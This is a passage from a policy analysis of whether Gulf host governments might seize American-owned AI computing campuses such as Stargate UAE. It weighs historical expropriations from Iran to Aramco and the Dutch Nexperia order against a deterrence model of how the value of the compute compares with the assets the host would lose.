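| Assets exposed in the West | About $12 billion | Citgo, worth under $10 billion in 2025 | About $300 billion |
| What the taker probably expected | Little response to the takeovers | Years of litigation | Sanctions, but no freeze of the reserves |
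| What led to the loss of the assets | The embassy seizure and a planned withdrawal of deposits | A dispute over who was president, then creditors' lawsuits | The invasion of Ukraine |
| Timing | Freeze five months after the first nationalizations | Loss of control after 12 years, and a sale unfinished after 19 | Freeze within four days of the invasion and before the takings |
| Outcome for the owners | A fund set up in 1981 paid the tribunal's awards | Most of the claims remain unpaid | Some insurance payments, and sales at large discounts |
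| Main failure | Washington made no threat, and the rulers put politics first | The penalty was slow and uncertain | Russia misjudged the response to the war, and then had little left to lose |

Washington first denied the three governments control of their assets because of an embassy, a disputed presidency and a war, not because any of them had expropriated a company. A Gulf ruler who studied these cases might conclude that US presidents save their strongest economic penalties for political crises and wars, and leave expropriation to be settled through legal claims.

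That conclusion could be wrong for an AI campus. A president might see a gigawatt of the best American chips as closer to a weapons stockpile than to an oil field, particularly if the host seemed likely to share them with China. But the host's ruler would have to guess whether the president would see it that way. Washington could remove much of the doubt by saying in advance that it would treat a campus seizure as a threat to national security and respond with an asset freeze.

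The value of the assets held hostage explains little about these failures. Russia had about 25 times as much at stake as Iran, unadjusted for inflation, and still went ahead. A larger fund in New York would not have led Chávez to expect a faster penalty or Khomeini to value his country's money above his revolution.

### Would a friendly monarchy behave differently?

These cases may be a poor guide to the Gulf monarchies, because the governments involved were hostile or revolutionary. Khomeini and Chávez won support by defying the United States, and Putin was already fighting a war that the West opposed. The Gulf monarchies, by contrast, want American companies to come. Their rulers have spent decades making their countries attractive to foreign investors, and much of their families' wealth depends on that reputation.

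The objection is a good one for the near future. Nothing in the three cases suggests that Abu Dhabi's current rulers are about to seize a campus from partners they have worked hard to attract. Taking foreign property was popular with Chávez's voters and Khomeini's followers, but the UAE's rulers would gain little popularity at home by expelling OpenAI.

A campus may outlast the government that invited it. Iran was a friendly monarchy when American companies invested there. On the last day of 1977 President Carter toasted it as "an island of stability", and the shah fled just over a year later. Libya's King Idris let American companies develop his country's oil and hosted a large American air base. Army officers under Muammar Qaddafi overthrew him in 1969, and within five years they had nationalized much of the American companies' property. In Venezuela, elected governments invited the oil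 companies in the 1990s, and Hugo Chávez took their projects a decade later. Expropriation can also happen without a change of government, as in Russia, where Putin himself had welcomed many of the investors whose property he later took.

The six Gulf monarchies have been more durable. None has fallen to a revolution since 1971, when the last of them became independent, although relatives have removed rulers in Oman and Qatar, among others, and Iraq occupied Kuwait for seven months. Six countries over 55 years make 330 country-years without a revolution. If the true risk were 0.9 percent a year in each country, the chance of seeing no revolutions over that period would be about 5 percent, so the risk is probably lower than that but may not be negligible.

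The risk then depends on how long the equipment lasts. At 0.9 percent a year, the chance of a revolution is about 4 percent over the five years that a generation of chips might remain useful, and about 20 percent over 25 years, a reasonable life for the buildings and power plants. At 0.2 percent a year, the figures are 1 percent and 5 percent. These estimates leave out the chance that an existing ruler changes his mind or that a hostile successor from the same family takes over. These may be more likely than a revolution in countries where citizens are a small minority of the population.

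A new government would get only the chips already there when it took power, and American companies might have some warning. The unrest in Iran lasted about a year before the shah fled. With that much warning, operators could delete model weights and the US government could stop new shipments, though neither could easily remove hundreds of thousands of installed chips.

The reserves in New York would still be there after a revolution, because they belong to the state and not to the fallen ruler. But the threat of losing them would probably deter the new government less than it had the old one. Revolutionaries who had just overthrown an American ally would expect Washington to freeze the reserves whatever they did with the campus, or to hand control of them to an exiled rival, as it did with Citgo after recognizing Guaidó.

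Washington could reduce this danger by promising that any government in Abu Dhabi would keep access to the country's assets as long as it left the campuses with their operators. The promise would be hard to believe, since Congress would be furious at a revolutionary government and the exiled family would have powerful friends in Washington. It would be especially hard to keep if the new rulers had taken Americans hostage.

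## When has interdependence prevented, softened or reversed a takeover?

Iran, Venezuela and Russia are easy to study because they took property. A government that wanted to do the same but held back for fear of losing its assets abroad would look like one that had never considered it.

The historical record of seizures can't show how often deterrence worked, because it doesn't show how many governments were tempted. Suppose 100 governments each host a valuable foreign plant, and two of them seize theirs. If 20 were tempted and fear of punishment stopped 18, deterrence worked 90 percent of the time. If only two were tempted and both went ahead, it never worked.

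Johns and Wellhausen (2016), in *Under One Roof*, add two more reasons why a host government might have no public dispute with a company. The two may have settled in private, or the company may have decided not to challenge what the government did.

The most informative cases are therefore those in which a government clearly wanted a foreign company's property but seized it gradually, paid for it or gave some of it back. Statistical studies can also help by comparing companies that would be costly to seize with companies that would not.

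### How often do governments take foreign property?

Tomz and Wright recorded expropriations from 1929 to 2004 in countries where Americans had direct investments. They counted nationalizations, forced sales, forced changes to contracts, and cases in which a government took control without claiming ownership, whether or not the government paid. By that definition, a host that took over American-owned chips would have expropriated them even if it paid a fair price and never claimed title.

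Expropriations came in waves, with the largest in the 1970s and smaller ones in the 1960s and just after 2000. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted 511 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1976, or about 30 a year, affecting 1,535 firms in 76 developing countries. The pace fell to a handful a year in the 1980s.

The fall in takeovers is weak evidence for deterrence, because by 1980 many governments already owned the oil fields and mines they had wanted most. The peak also casts some doubt on the idea that money held abroad discourages governments from takeovers, since oil exporters were building up huge deposits in Western banks during the same decade.

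Nearly 70 percent of countries either both defaulted on foreign debt and expropriated foreign investors at some point, or did neither. Tomz and Wright calculate that so strong a pattern would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would probably both count as expropriators because of their oil takeovers in the 1970s.

Governments rarely defaulted on foreign loans and expropriated foreign property at the same time. Defaults peaked in the 1930s and 1980s, but expropriations did not. One explanation is that punishment is narrow, so a government that takes a foreign mine can still borrow from foreign banks. If that is right, a Gulf ruler who seized a campus could expect lenders to keep lending unless Washington forced them to stop. Another explanation is that governments took whatever foreigners had most of, which was factories and mines in the 1970s and loans in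 the 1980s.

Tomz and Wright also modeled broad punishment, in which cheating one kind of investor ruins relations with all of them. Governments in that model nearly always defaulted and expropriated together, because after the first offense they had no reason to hold back from the second. The same could happen with AI campuses. If Washington promised to cut off money, chips and protection after any seizure, it would probably face fewer seizures, but a host that did seize one would have good reason to take every American data center in the country at once.

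*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) examined nationalizations from 1960 to 2006 in oil, an industry with very large assets. It found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The price result also held in comparisons of the same country at different times. This fits the idea that a campus would be most tempting to seize during a worldwide shortage of computing. However, a government can sell oil to anyone, and would find it harder to sell computing on chips it had just taken from Americans.

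### Are well-connected companies safer?

Johns and Wellhausen think a company's suppliers and customers can protect it. If a government takes a refinery, the local firms that serve it lose business too, so they lobby to stop the takeover.

The first of their two tests used 94 arbitration cases that American companies filed against 38 governments between 2002 and 2012, measured against the amount of American investment in each country. Countries that traded more with American firms through supply chains faced fewer cases relative to that investment. The result was statistically significant in three of four versions of the test, but only at the loose 10 percent level, and the models explained just 2 or 3 percent of the variation. Rwanda's score in 2010 was about 500 times the average because it had so little American investment, so a few small countries may have affected the results a lot.

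For the second test, Johns and Wellhausen surveyed American companies in Russia, contacting 703 people and getting 56 replies. They asked how worried each company was, on a scale from 1 to 4, about the government taking its property or reducing its value. After adjusting for industry, size and other differences, they found that companies buying less than a quarter of their supplies from Russian firms scored about 1.6 points higher than companies buying at least three-quarters. That is a large difference, but only seven companies were in the more worried group. Eight companies that bought nothing from Russian firms were the least worried, which the theory doesn't explain well.

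The survey gives little reason to think that a giant campus would be safer because of its size. Johns and Wellhausen found no significant sign that companies with larger investments were safer, although the theory predicted they would be, because a more valuable company gives its partners more reason to protect it. Companies did feel safer in industries that foreign firms dominated, perhaps because the Russian government would have struggled to run what it seized. G42 already builds and runs data centers, so a campus in Abu Dhabi would have less of that protection.

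The paper also describes a takeover that a government quickly reversed. In October 2014 Romania seized assets of the Russian oil company Lukoil in a tax dispute, forced its refinery to close and threatened to nationalize it. The Russian ambassador pointed out how much of Romania's economy depended on the refinery, rather than threatening punishment. The refinery supplied local chemical plants and filling stations and gave work to a Romanian oil transporter. It reopened after a week.

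Romania suffered this loss without any decision in Moscow. The loss therefore belongs in C, the certain cost in the seizure condition, and deters more reliably than a freeze that a president might not order. A campus could have the same protection if many Emirati businesses and ministries came to rely on OpenAI's models, as Abu Dhabi's food-import officials have begun to do. A campus that served only customers abroad would have few local defenders, because its main suppliers would be G42 and state power companies, whose owners would decide whether to seize it.

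Personal connections seem to protect a company less well than commercial ones. Johns and Wellhausen compared two foreign energy companies in Azerbaijan, using 14 interviews conducted there. BP had a deep network of local suppliers and kept its contract. Barmek, a Turkish firm that ran the capital's electricity grid, relied on its friendship with a minister. The police arrested the minister in October 2005, and by the next year the state had brought 30 criminal cases against Barmek's employees. Two cases are weak evidence, but the comparison is probably relevant to American firms that rely on their friendship with one sheikh.

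### Saudi Arabia buys out Aramco

Saudi Arabia took over the largest American investment in the Gulf while it depended heavily on the United States. In 1972 four American companies owned all of Aramco, which produced nearly all the kingdom's oil. Standard Oil of California, Texaco and Exxon held 30 percent each, and Mobil held 10 percent.

The Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, did not want to nationalize the company outright. He proposed "participation", in which the government would buy a share and keep the Americans as partners. They resisted until King Faisal warned them in 1972 that he would act without their agreement if he had to.

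| Date | Saudi share of Aramco | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 1973 | 25 percent | The first step of an agreement that would reach 51 percent in the early 1980s |
| June 1974 | 60 percent | A new agreement, backdated to January |
| 1976 | 60 percent | The two sides agree in principle on a full buyout |
| 1980 | 100 percent | The government completes the purchase, backdated to 1976 |

The takeover was gradual but faster than agreed. Within 18 months the Saudis had passed the 51 percent stake planned for the early 1980s, as obsolescing bargain theory would predict.

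Saudi Arabia did pay, but the final price was based on book value, which is roughly what the companies had spent on equipment, minus wear. It left out the oil in the ground, which was worth far more. The American companies also stayed on to run the fields for a fee of about 21 cents a barrel and kept the right to sell most of the oil. At 9 million barrels a day, the fee alone came to about $690 million a year. The state company now called Saudi Aramco didn't take over operations until 1988.

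Long before then, the Saudi government could decide who got the oil. In October 1973 it cut production and banned shipments to the United States because Washington was resupplying Israel during a war. Americans still owned three-quarters of Aramco and held its top jobs. Yet they carried out the embargo, including an order to stop supplying the US military, because they feared losing everything if they refused.

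A country hosting an AI campus could likewise order its American operator to cut off a particular customer. The operator might well obey to keep operating there, and Washington would then have no seizure to punish.

### Did dollars and weapons make the difference?

Saudi Arabia's oil income rose from about $4 billion in 1973 to more than $22 billion in 1974, and Washington wanted that money to come back to the United States. In July 1974 the Treasury secretary, William Simon, flew to Jeddah. By the end of the year the two governments had confidentially arranged for Saudi Arabia to buy US government debt outside the usual auctions. The Treasury hid the size of the Saudi holdings by publishing one combined figure for several oil exporters. According to a 2016 Bloomberg account based partly on diplomatic cables, the United States would in return buy Saudi oil and supply military aid and equipment.

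American protection grew as well. The United States helped modernize the Saudi National Guard, agreed in 1978 to sell the kingdom 60 F-15 fighters, and sent radar planes in 1980 when Iraq and Iran went to war. By the time the kingdom finished buying Aramco, it therefore relied on the United States to hold its savings and defend it.

The bonds cannot explain why Saudi Arabia began the takeover gradually, because it agreed on the first 25 percent in 1972 and had 60 percent by June 1974, a month before Simon's trip. They might explain why it took until 1980 to complete the purchase, but the companies and the government also had complicated terms to settle.

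Military dependence is a better candidate because it was older. Among the neighbors, the governments that had broken with the West took over oil companies more abruptly. Libya sent American and British forces home in 1970 and nationalized BP's share of a large field the next year. Iraq signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in April 1972 and nationalized its main foreign oil company that June. Qatar and Abu Dhabi, like Saudi Arabia, started with a minority share. Kuwait's first stake, in 1974, was 60 percent, but the companies agreed to it. However, governments that liked the West would have needed its protection and also had other reasons to treat its companies more gently, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

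The best evidence is that the Saudis kept American engineers and sales networks, and paid well for both. This suggests they cared most about losing the companies' skills and customers. For an AI campus, the equivalent would be future chips, software and models, more than money held in New York.

Interdependence probably softened the Aramco takeover, but Washington never tested whether interdependence could have prevented it. The US government did not threaten to freeze Saudi money over Aramco, and the companies accepted terms they disliked because the alternative was worse. The Saudis had found a form of takeover that the United States would tolerate. The United States did not punish them for the embargo either. Some American officials talked about using force to secure Gulf oil, but in June 1974, less than three months after the embargo ended, the two countries set up a joint commission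 on economic cooperation.

Abu Dhabi's own record is even more relevant. It took 25 percent of its main onshore oil company in 1973 and raised its stake to 60 percent in 1974. It could have taken the rest in the 1970s but chose not to. Western companies kept the other 40 percent until their concession expired in 2014, and Abu Dhabi then sold new shares to foreign companies, including some from Asia. The emirate had a small population and needed foreign expertise, and it is hard to tell how much fear of punishment influenced its choice.

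### The Dutch order at Nexperia

The recent dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia involved a much faster takeover, in a Western democracy. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

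Each country had something the other needed. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then sent them to Asia to be cut into chips, packaged and tested. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, the head of its Chinese business told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*).

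On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952 (Dutch government, 2025). In a letter to parliament that November, he accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company that Zhang controlled (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). He also said there were plans to close or greatly shrink the European sites. The order let Karremans block or reverse company decisions that might harm production. He insisted that the order was not a takeover, and Wingtech kept its title to the shares.

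China retaliated on 4 October, eight days before the Dutch government publicly announced the order, by barring Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting without a license. It may also have been responding to the United States, which on 29 September had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. Nexperia was affected because Wingtech was on the list.

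Customers soon ran short of chips, and some had to halt production. Honda stopped work at a plant in Mexico. On 1 November the United States and China announced a deal to restart the exports, and DW reported that day that China would exempt shipments that met its criteria. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it.

Karremans called the suspension a response to Chinese goodwill. But he also told parliament that China was now granting export licenses and that suspending the order would help the talks, so the pressure very probably worked. China had failed to prevent the order, though. It had made no public threat to stop Nexperia's exports, and Karremans had designed the order so that production and exports everywhere would continue as normal. He seems not to have expected China to cut off exports, and so misjudged the response to his action, as Russia did over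 its reserves.

### Why the Dutch retreat was only partial

Karremans could safely suspend his order because a Dutch court had already removed Zhang. On 1 October, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, to investigate the business. On 7 October, the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and put all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. The government took part in the hearing to explain its order, but the court did not base its decision on that order.

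China could bargain with the minister, but he could not reverse a court ruling in return. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares and has only temporarily lost its majority of the votes. Nexperia must also still tell the minister when it moves equipment or knowledge between its sites, according to the law firm Loyens &amp; Loeff's *Government intervention*.

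The company meanwhile split along national lines. Its Dutch side stopped sending wafers to China, and its five Chinese subsidiaries stopped taking orders from the Netherlands. In *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026), Evertiq reports that most of the company's trouble in 2025 came from losing control of those subsidiaries. Its revenue barely changed, at $2.04 billion. Wingtech did worse, losing about $93 million in the first nine months of 2026 after a profit of $225 million a year earlier, and its shares fell by more than 70 percent over the year.

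Both governments have tried to calm things down. In July 2026 they agreed to create a better environment for the companies to settle, according to Wang (2026), in *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*. The companies have gone on fighting:

- In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan, asking for $1.2 billion and the return of its control.
- In August it announced that the Dongguan court had frozen about $315 million of assets, along with the shares in the five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia answered that it had not controlled those businesses since October 2025.
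- On 11 November the Amsterdam court told Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeyed. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).
- By mid-November the officials whom the court had appointed were preparing to ask investors whether they wanted a stake in Nexperia, as Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports.

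Using the hostages also made them less valuable. The Chinese plants found other sources of wafers, and the Dutch side arranged packaging elsewhere and invested more in its own factories. China probably could not cause the same shortage by closing the Dongguan plant again. A Gulf host that lost its American chips would start looking for substitutes at once, so Washington's best chance of a settlement might come in the first weeks.

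### Would a Gulf takeover be slow or sudden?

A slow, paid takeover is more likely while relations are good. Gulf governments took over their oil companies that way, and the host's side already owns much of the Abu Dhabi campus. The host might buy an American owner's machines in stages and pay the company a fee to keep its engineers there. Washington would probably tolerate this, as it tolerated Saudi Arabia's purchase of Aramco.

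The buyout price could still be low. Suppose an American company installs $30 billion of chips and writes them down evenly over five years. After three years, their book value is $12 billion. If computing is scarce, the chips might be worth twice that to the host, which would then gain $12 billion in value from a buyout at book value, even though it looked like a normal sale. An American owner could protect itself by writing a market-price formula into the contract before the chips arrive.

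But the Aramco method is too slow for capturing existing chips. Saudi Arabia took seven years to buy the company, and the oil was still in the ground at the end. Chips installed at the start of such a buyout would be nearly worthless by the time it finished. A patient host could still gain control of the site, the power supply and a share of each new generation of chips this way, but it would have to move within months if it wanted a particular cluster for a particular job.

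That makes a sudden takeover more likely in a crisis. Karremans acted quickly because he thought the owner was about to move production out of reach. A Gulf ruler might think the same if an American operator prepared to delete its models and leave, or if Washington seemed about to cut off chip supplies. The ruler might not need troops, and could instead declare computing an essential supply, appoint an official who could block the operator's decisions, and let a local court suspend the American manager. None of this would change legal title, and the host could cite the Dutch order as a precedent.

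Each side would then probably keep what was on its own soil. The host would have the chips but might lose the best models, spare parts and new deliveries. The United States could freeze Gulf assets but would have no quick way to get the machines back. If the losses pushed the host to compromise, it could suspend its emergency order but leave a court-appointed manager in place, as the Dutch did. Washington would need to check who was actually running the machines before releasing any money or chips in return.

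## Does deterrence weaken once the host has a large stock of compute?

The more compute (AI computing power) a campus has, the more a host gains by seizing it. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus would be 25 times as large as its first phase. The UAE's savings in the United States and its need for American protection won't necessarily grow as fast, so the threat of losing them might not protect the finished campus even if it easily protects the first phase.

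### What would the compute be worth?

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, uses a financial model to estimate that a new 100 MW data center full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity. The model assumes that customers pay about $10 an hour per chip and use the chips 70 percent of the time. At that rate, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would take in about $4.8 billion a year, the full gigawatt $24 billion, and a 5 GW campus $120 billion. Electricity would cost less than 5 percent of revenue.

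Large customers seem to pay less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on rented compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. If its capacity averaged 1.25 GW, it paid about $13 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's plan to spend $50 billion in 2026 implies nearly the same price if its capacity reaches 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year, as some forecasters expect.

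A host that seized the chips would probably earn less than either figure, because few companies would rent time on stolen machines. But the compute might be worth more than that to the host's own military or AI developers.

### Three sizes of campus

Seizure benefits the host on balance when the probability of punishment is below (G − C)/(H + F). G is the host's gain from seizure, and C is the loss it would suffer even if it weren't punished. If it were punished, it would also lose H, its assets abroad, and F, its future access to chips, investment and protection.

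If the chips lose the same share of their value every year, the gain is

G = θvK / (1 − β(1 − d))

- K is the size of the campus in gigawatts.
- v is the revenue per gigawatt in the first year.
- θ is the share of that revenue the host could realize after a seizure.
- d is the share of their value that the chips lose each year.
- β is how much the ruler values a dollar next year relative to a dollar today.

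The host gets θvK in the first year, β(1 − d) times as much in the second, and so on. The formula is the sum of that series.

In this illustration, the host realizes half the revenue, the chips lose 40 percent of their value a year, β is 0.9, and C is zero. H is $100 billion, about what a five-year freeze would cost the UAE if it really has $1 trillion in the United States, and F is $200 billion. For the full gigawatt, G is then $12 billion/0.46, or about $26 billion.

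| | 200 MW | 1 GW | 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year revenue | $4.8 billion | $24 billion | $120 billion |
| Gain from seizure | $5 billion | $26 billion | $130 billion |
| Seizure pays if the chance of punishment is below | 2% | 9% | 43% |

A host would seize a 200 MW campus only if it were almost certain of escaping punishment, but it would seize a 5 GW campus even if it thought there was a 40 percent chance that Washington would punish it.

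Setting C at zero makes seizure look more attractive. The assumption is roughly right if an American company owns the chips and the host earns only a modest rent for land and power. But if G42 owned the chips and rented them to OpenAI at $13 billion per gigawatt, with the rent falling by 40 percent a year, the lost rent would be worth about $28 billion per gigawatt. That exceeds the $26 billion gain from seizure, so the host would lose money by seizing the chips even if Washington did nothing.

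The other assumptions matter too. The next table shows how the threshold changes when one of them does.

| Change from the starting case | 200 MW | 1 GW | 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 9% | 43% |
| Revenue is $13 billion per gigawatt | 1% | 5% | 24% |
| The host realizes all of the revenue | 3% | 17% | 87% |
| The chips lose 20 percent of their value a year | 3% | 14% | 71% |
| H is $37 billion and F is $100 billion | 4% | 19% | 95% |

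The first 200 MW looks safe in every row. The result for 5 GW ranges from fairly safe to almost undefended, so the 43 percent is not a reliable forecast.

The share of revenue a host could earn after a seizure depends partly on who ran the machines beforehand. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, finds that AI partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia vary significantly in how much operational control American companies keep. A host whose own engineers already ran the cluster could keep more of it working.

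The chance of punishment would probably also rise with the size of the campus. A president might leave the loss of $7.6 billion of equipment to lawyers, but could hardly do the same with $190 billion. However, American companies that depended on 5 GW in one country would press much harder for a quick settlement.

### Can the stakes grow with the campus?

If H and F grow in proportion to the campus, the threshold stays the same, because K then multiplies both the numerator and denominator and cancels out. For example, 26/300 and 130/1,500 are both about 9 percent.

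But this means a 5 GW campus would need $1.5 trillion at stake to be as safe as a 1 GW campus with $300 billion at stake. That is more than the UAE says it has invested in the United States, and a freeze would cost it only part of the value of those investments.

Some of the stakes would grow automatically, because a larger campus needs more replacement chips. Suppose half of the $200 billion in F is the value of future chips for a 1 GW campus. At 5 GW, those chips would be worth $500 billion. H and F would then total $700 billion, and the threshold would be 19 percent instead of 43 percent.

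The UAE's promise to match its campuses with data centers in America would also help. If the UAE owned $190 billion of these data centers outright and expected to lose them all, the threshold for 5 GW would fall from 43 to 27 percent. If it put up a fifth of the money and borrowed the rest, the threshold would fall only to 39 percent. The full match and the larger chip supply together would lower the threshold to 15 percent. Deterrence would then weaken somewhat as the campus grew, but far less than if the stakes stayed fixed.

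### How quickly would a seized campus fall behind?

Rapid growth elsewhere makes a seized campus less important. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total stock tripled in 2025 and then grew 2.6 times in a year, which is also a doubling about every nine months.

At that rate, world capacity would double four times in three years. A host that started with 4 percent of the world's compute and got no more chips would end up with 0.25 percent. If growth slowed to one doubling a year, the host would end up with 0.5 percent.

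The largest single sites have grown faster still. Epoch AI reports that their record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the host seized the world's largest campus and that pace held, the campus would be about one thirty-fifth the size of the largest site three years later.

Newer chips do much more computing with the same electricity. The Amazon data center that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of power and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Stargate UAE should get about 2 million H100-equivalents from 1 GW. Part of the difference comes from Amazon using its own chips, but a host stuck with old hardware would fall behind in the same way every time its rivals upgraded.

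Compute can hold its value even as its share falls, though. The price of an hour on an AI chip has risen by about 30 percent in 2026, according to Epoch AI, because demand has outrun supply. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which opened in 2024, and part of its successor. If prices held steady for four years and the chips then became worthless, the threshold for 5 GW would be 69 percent. A 40 percent yearly loss of value is therefore a guess about a market where chips are less scarce. That rate might still fit a seized cluster, because broken parts would be hard to replace.

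Old chips also become more useful as software improves. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen at least ninefold a year. A host under sanctions could still download open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and get some of that benefit from the chips it had seized.

Obsolescence therefore deters some hosts more than others. A ruler who wants to compete with OpenAI needs new chips every year, but one who wants to run surveillance systems or plan military operations might be content with three-year-old machines.

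### How much of the world's compute is in the Gulf?

The Gulf probably has less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute today. No public source gives a separate figure for the region, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* sets an upper limit. Since 2022, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 percent, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries.

Export approvals allow a rough count from below:

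- Microsoft's licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 A100s come to around 19,000 H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI counts an A100 as about a third of an H100.
- If G42 and Humain could each buy 35,000 GB300 chips under their 2025 approvals, and a chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, those come to 175,000.

That makes nearly 200,000 H100-equivalents. Some may not have arrived, but the count leaves out chips installed before the controls began and any imported by approved companies since July 2026. The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and at recent growth rates the total should now be 50 to 60 million. The Gulf would then have about 0.4 percent of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase of Stargate UAE would add 253,000 H100-equivalents, which would more than double that share. The first phase would use a fifth of the project's full gigawatt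 of power but provide only about an eighth of its compute, probably because later phases would get newer chips.

The full gigawatt would be 3 to 4 percent of the world's compute if it were running today, but the world will have much more compute by the time the campus reaches 5 GW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a projection that AI data centers will use more than 100 GW by 2030, so 5 GW would be less than 5 percent of the total. Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that the Middle East would have over 6 GW of data centers by 2030, or roughly 6 percent of that total at most.

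Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host AI data centers to members of the oil cartel OPEC. They think a host with even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real harm if it could credibly take that share offline. A host with 5 percent might therefore win concessions by threatening to switch off the power, without seizing the chips.

At its full one gigawatt, Stargate UAE would have more compute than the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

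### When the campus is finished

The promise of more chips restrains a host most while the campus is still growing. Once the campus is finished, the host has less to gain from the foreign companies, as the theory of the obsolescing bargain predicts.

However, unlike a mine, an AI campus is never finished. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that operators replace their chips every four years, and cite research that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of a data center's cost. For a 5 GW campus, that would mean about $150 billion of new equipment every four years, so the host would still depend on American suppliers after the last building opened.

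The timing of deliveries matters more. Suppose a campus replaces all its chips at once every four years, and each new set has a net value of S to the host.

| | Just before a delivery | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Value of future chips to a patient ruler (β = 0.9) | 2.9 × S | 1.9 × S |
| Value of future chips to an impatient ruler (β = 0.5) | 1.07 × S | 0.07 × S |

The day after a delivery, a patient ruler would still have about two-thirds as much to lose from a cutoff as the day before. For an impatient ruler, the threat of a cutoff would be about 94 percent weaker, just when the chips on the campus were most valuable. The ruler would still stand to lose money and protection, but the obvious time to plan a seizure would be right after a delivery.

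### Could a few months of compute be decisive?

Some people think a short period of intense AI progress could give one country a lasting advantage. AI systems able to do the work of AI researchers could help design better systems, which would speed up the next round of research. More chips would let more of these systems work at once. A ruler who believed this might focus on the next six months and give little weight to sanctions over the next ten years.

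One way to represent that belief is to lower β from 0.9 to 0.5, which cuts the value of the future benefits from $200 billion to about $22 billion. The ruler also cares less about later revenue from the chips, so the gain shrinks too, but by much less.

| | 200 MW | 1 GW | 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient ruler | 2% | 9% | 43% |
| Impatient ruler who would lose $100 billion abroad at once | 3% | 14% | 70% |
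| Impatient ruler who would lose $20 billion a year for five years | 6% | 28% | Over 100% |

The last row may be the most realistic, because a freeze does its damage gradually. An impatient ruler would discount the $100 billion cost of a five-year freeze to about $39 billion, so even certain punishment would not deter the seizure of a 5 GW campus.

A patient ruler might also seize the campus in the hope of becoming too powerful to punish. Suppose the ruler thinks the seized chips might produce AI that is worth $1 trillion and powerful enough to deter Washington from responding. If that fails, the ruler expects the ordinary gain and a 50 percent chance of losing $300 billion. For a 1 GW campus, failure means an expected net loss of $124 billion, so seizure pays if the chance of success is above 11 percent. For a 5 GW campus, the expected net loss is only $20 billion, so a 2 percent chance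 of success would be enough.

There is some evidence for the belief. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. It also found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August, and that 6 percent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that compute compounds because a developer with more of it builds better models, which bring in more revenue and help produce the next generation.

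A large campus could also train a leading model quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and large runs often achieve around 40 percent of that. At that rate, the first phase of Stargate UAE, with 253,000 H100-equivalents, could repeat the Grok 4 run in about two months. The full gigawatt, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, could repeat it in about a week, or complete a run five times as large in about five weeks.

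A host that can finish a final training run quickly still needs experiments, data and people who know what to try before it can develop a leading model, and American staff would probably leave after a seizure. The growth in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents may overstate how much faster their research goes.

The Gulf's small share of world compute is a stronger objection. If a few months of compute could decide the contest, the United States would be much more likely to win, because it has about 20 times as much compute as Stargate UAE would provide even when completed. A seizure would also give American companies and the government reason to hurry.

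A technical lead might not last long enough to be decisive either. On cybersecurity tests, the best open-weight models are only six to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. If the host gained a six-month lead, its rivals might soon catch up. But the short gap also means that the host could download a model with strong hacking skills and run many copies of it on seized chips. That might worry Washington even if the host never trained a leading model of its own.

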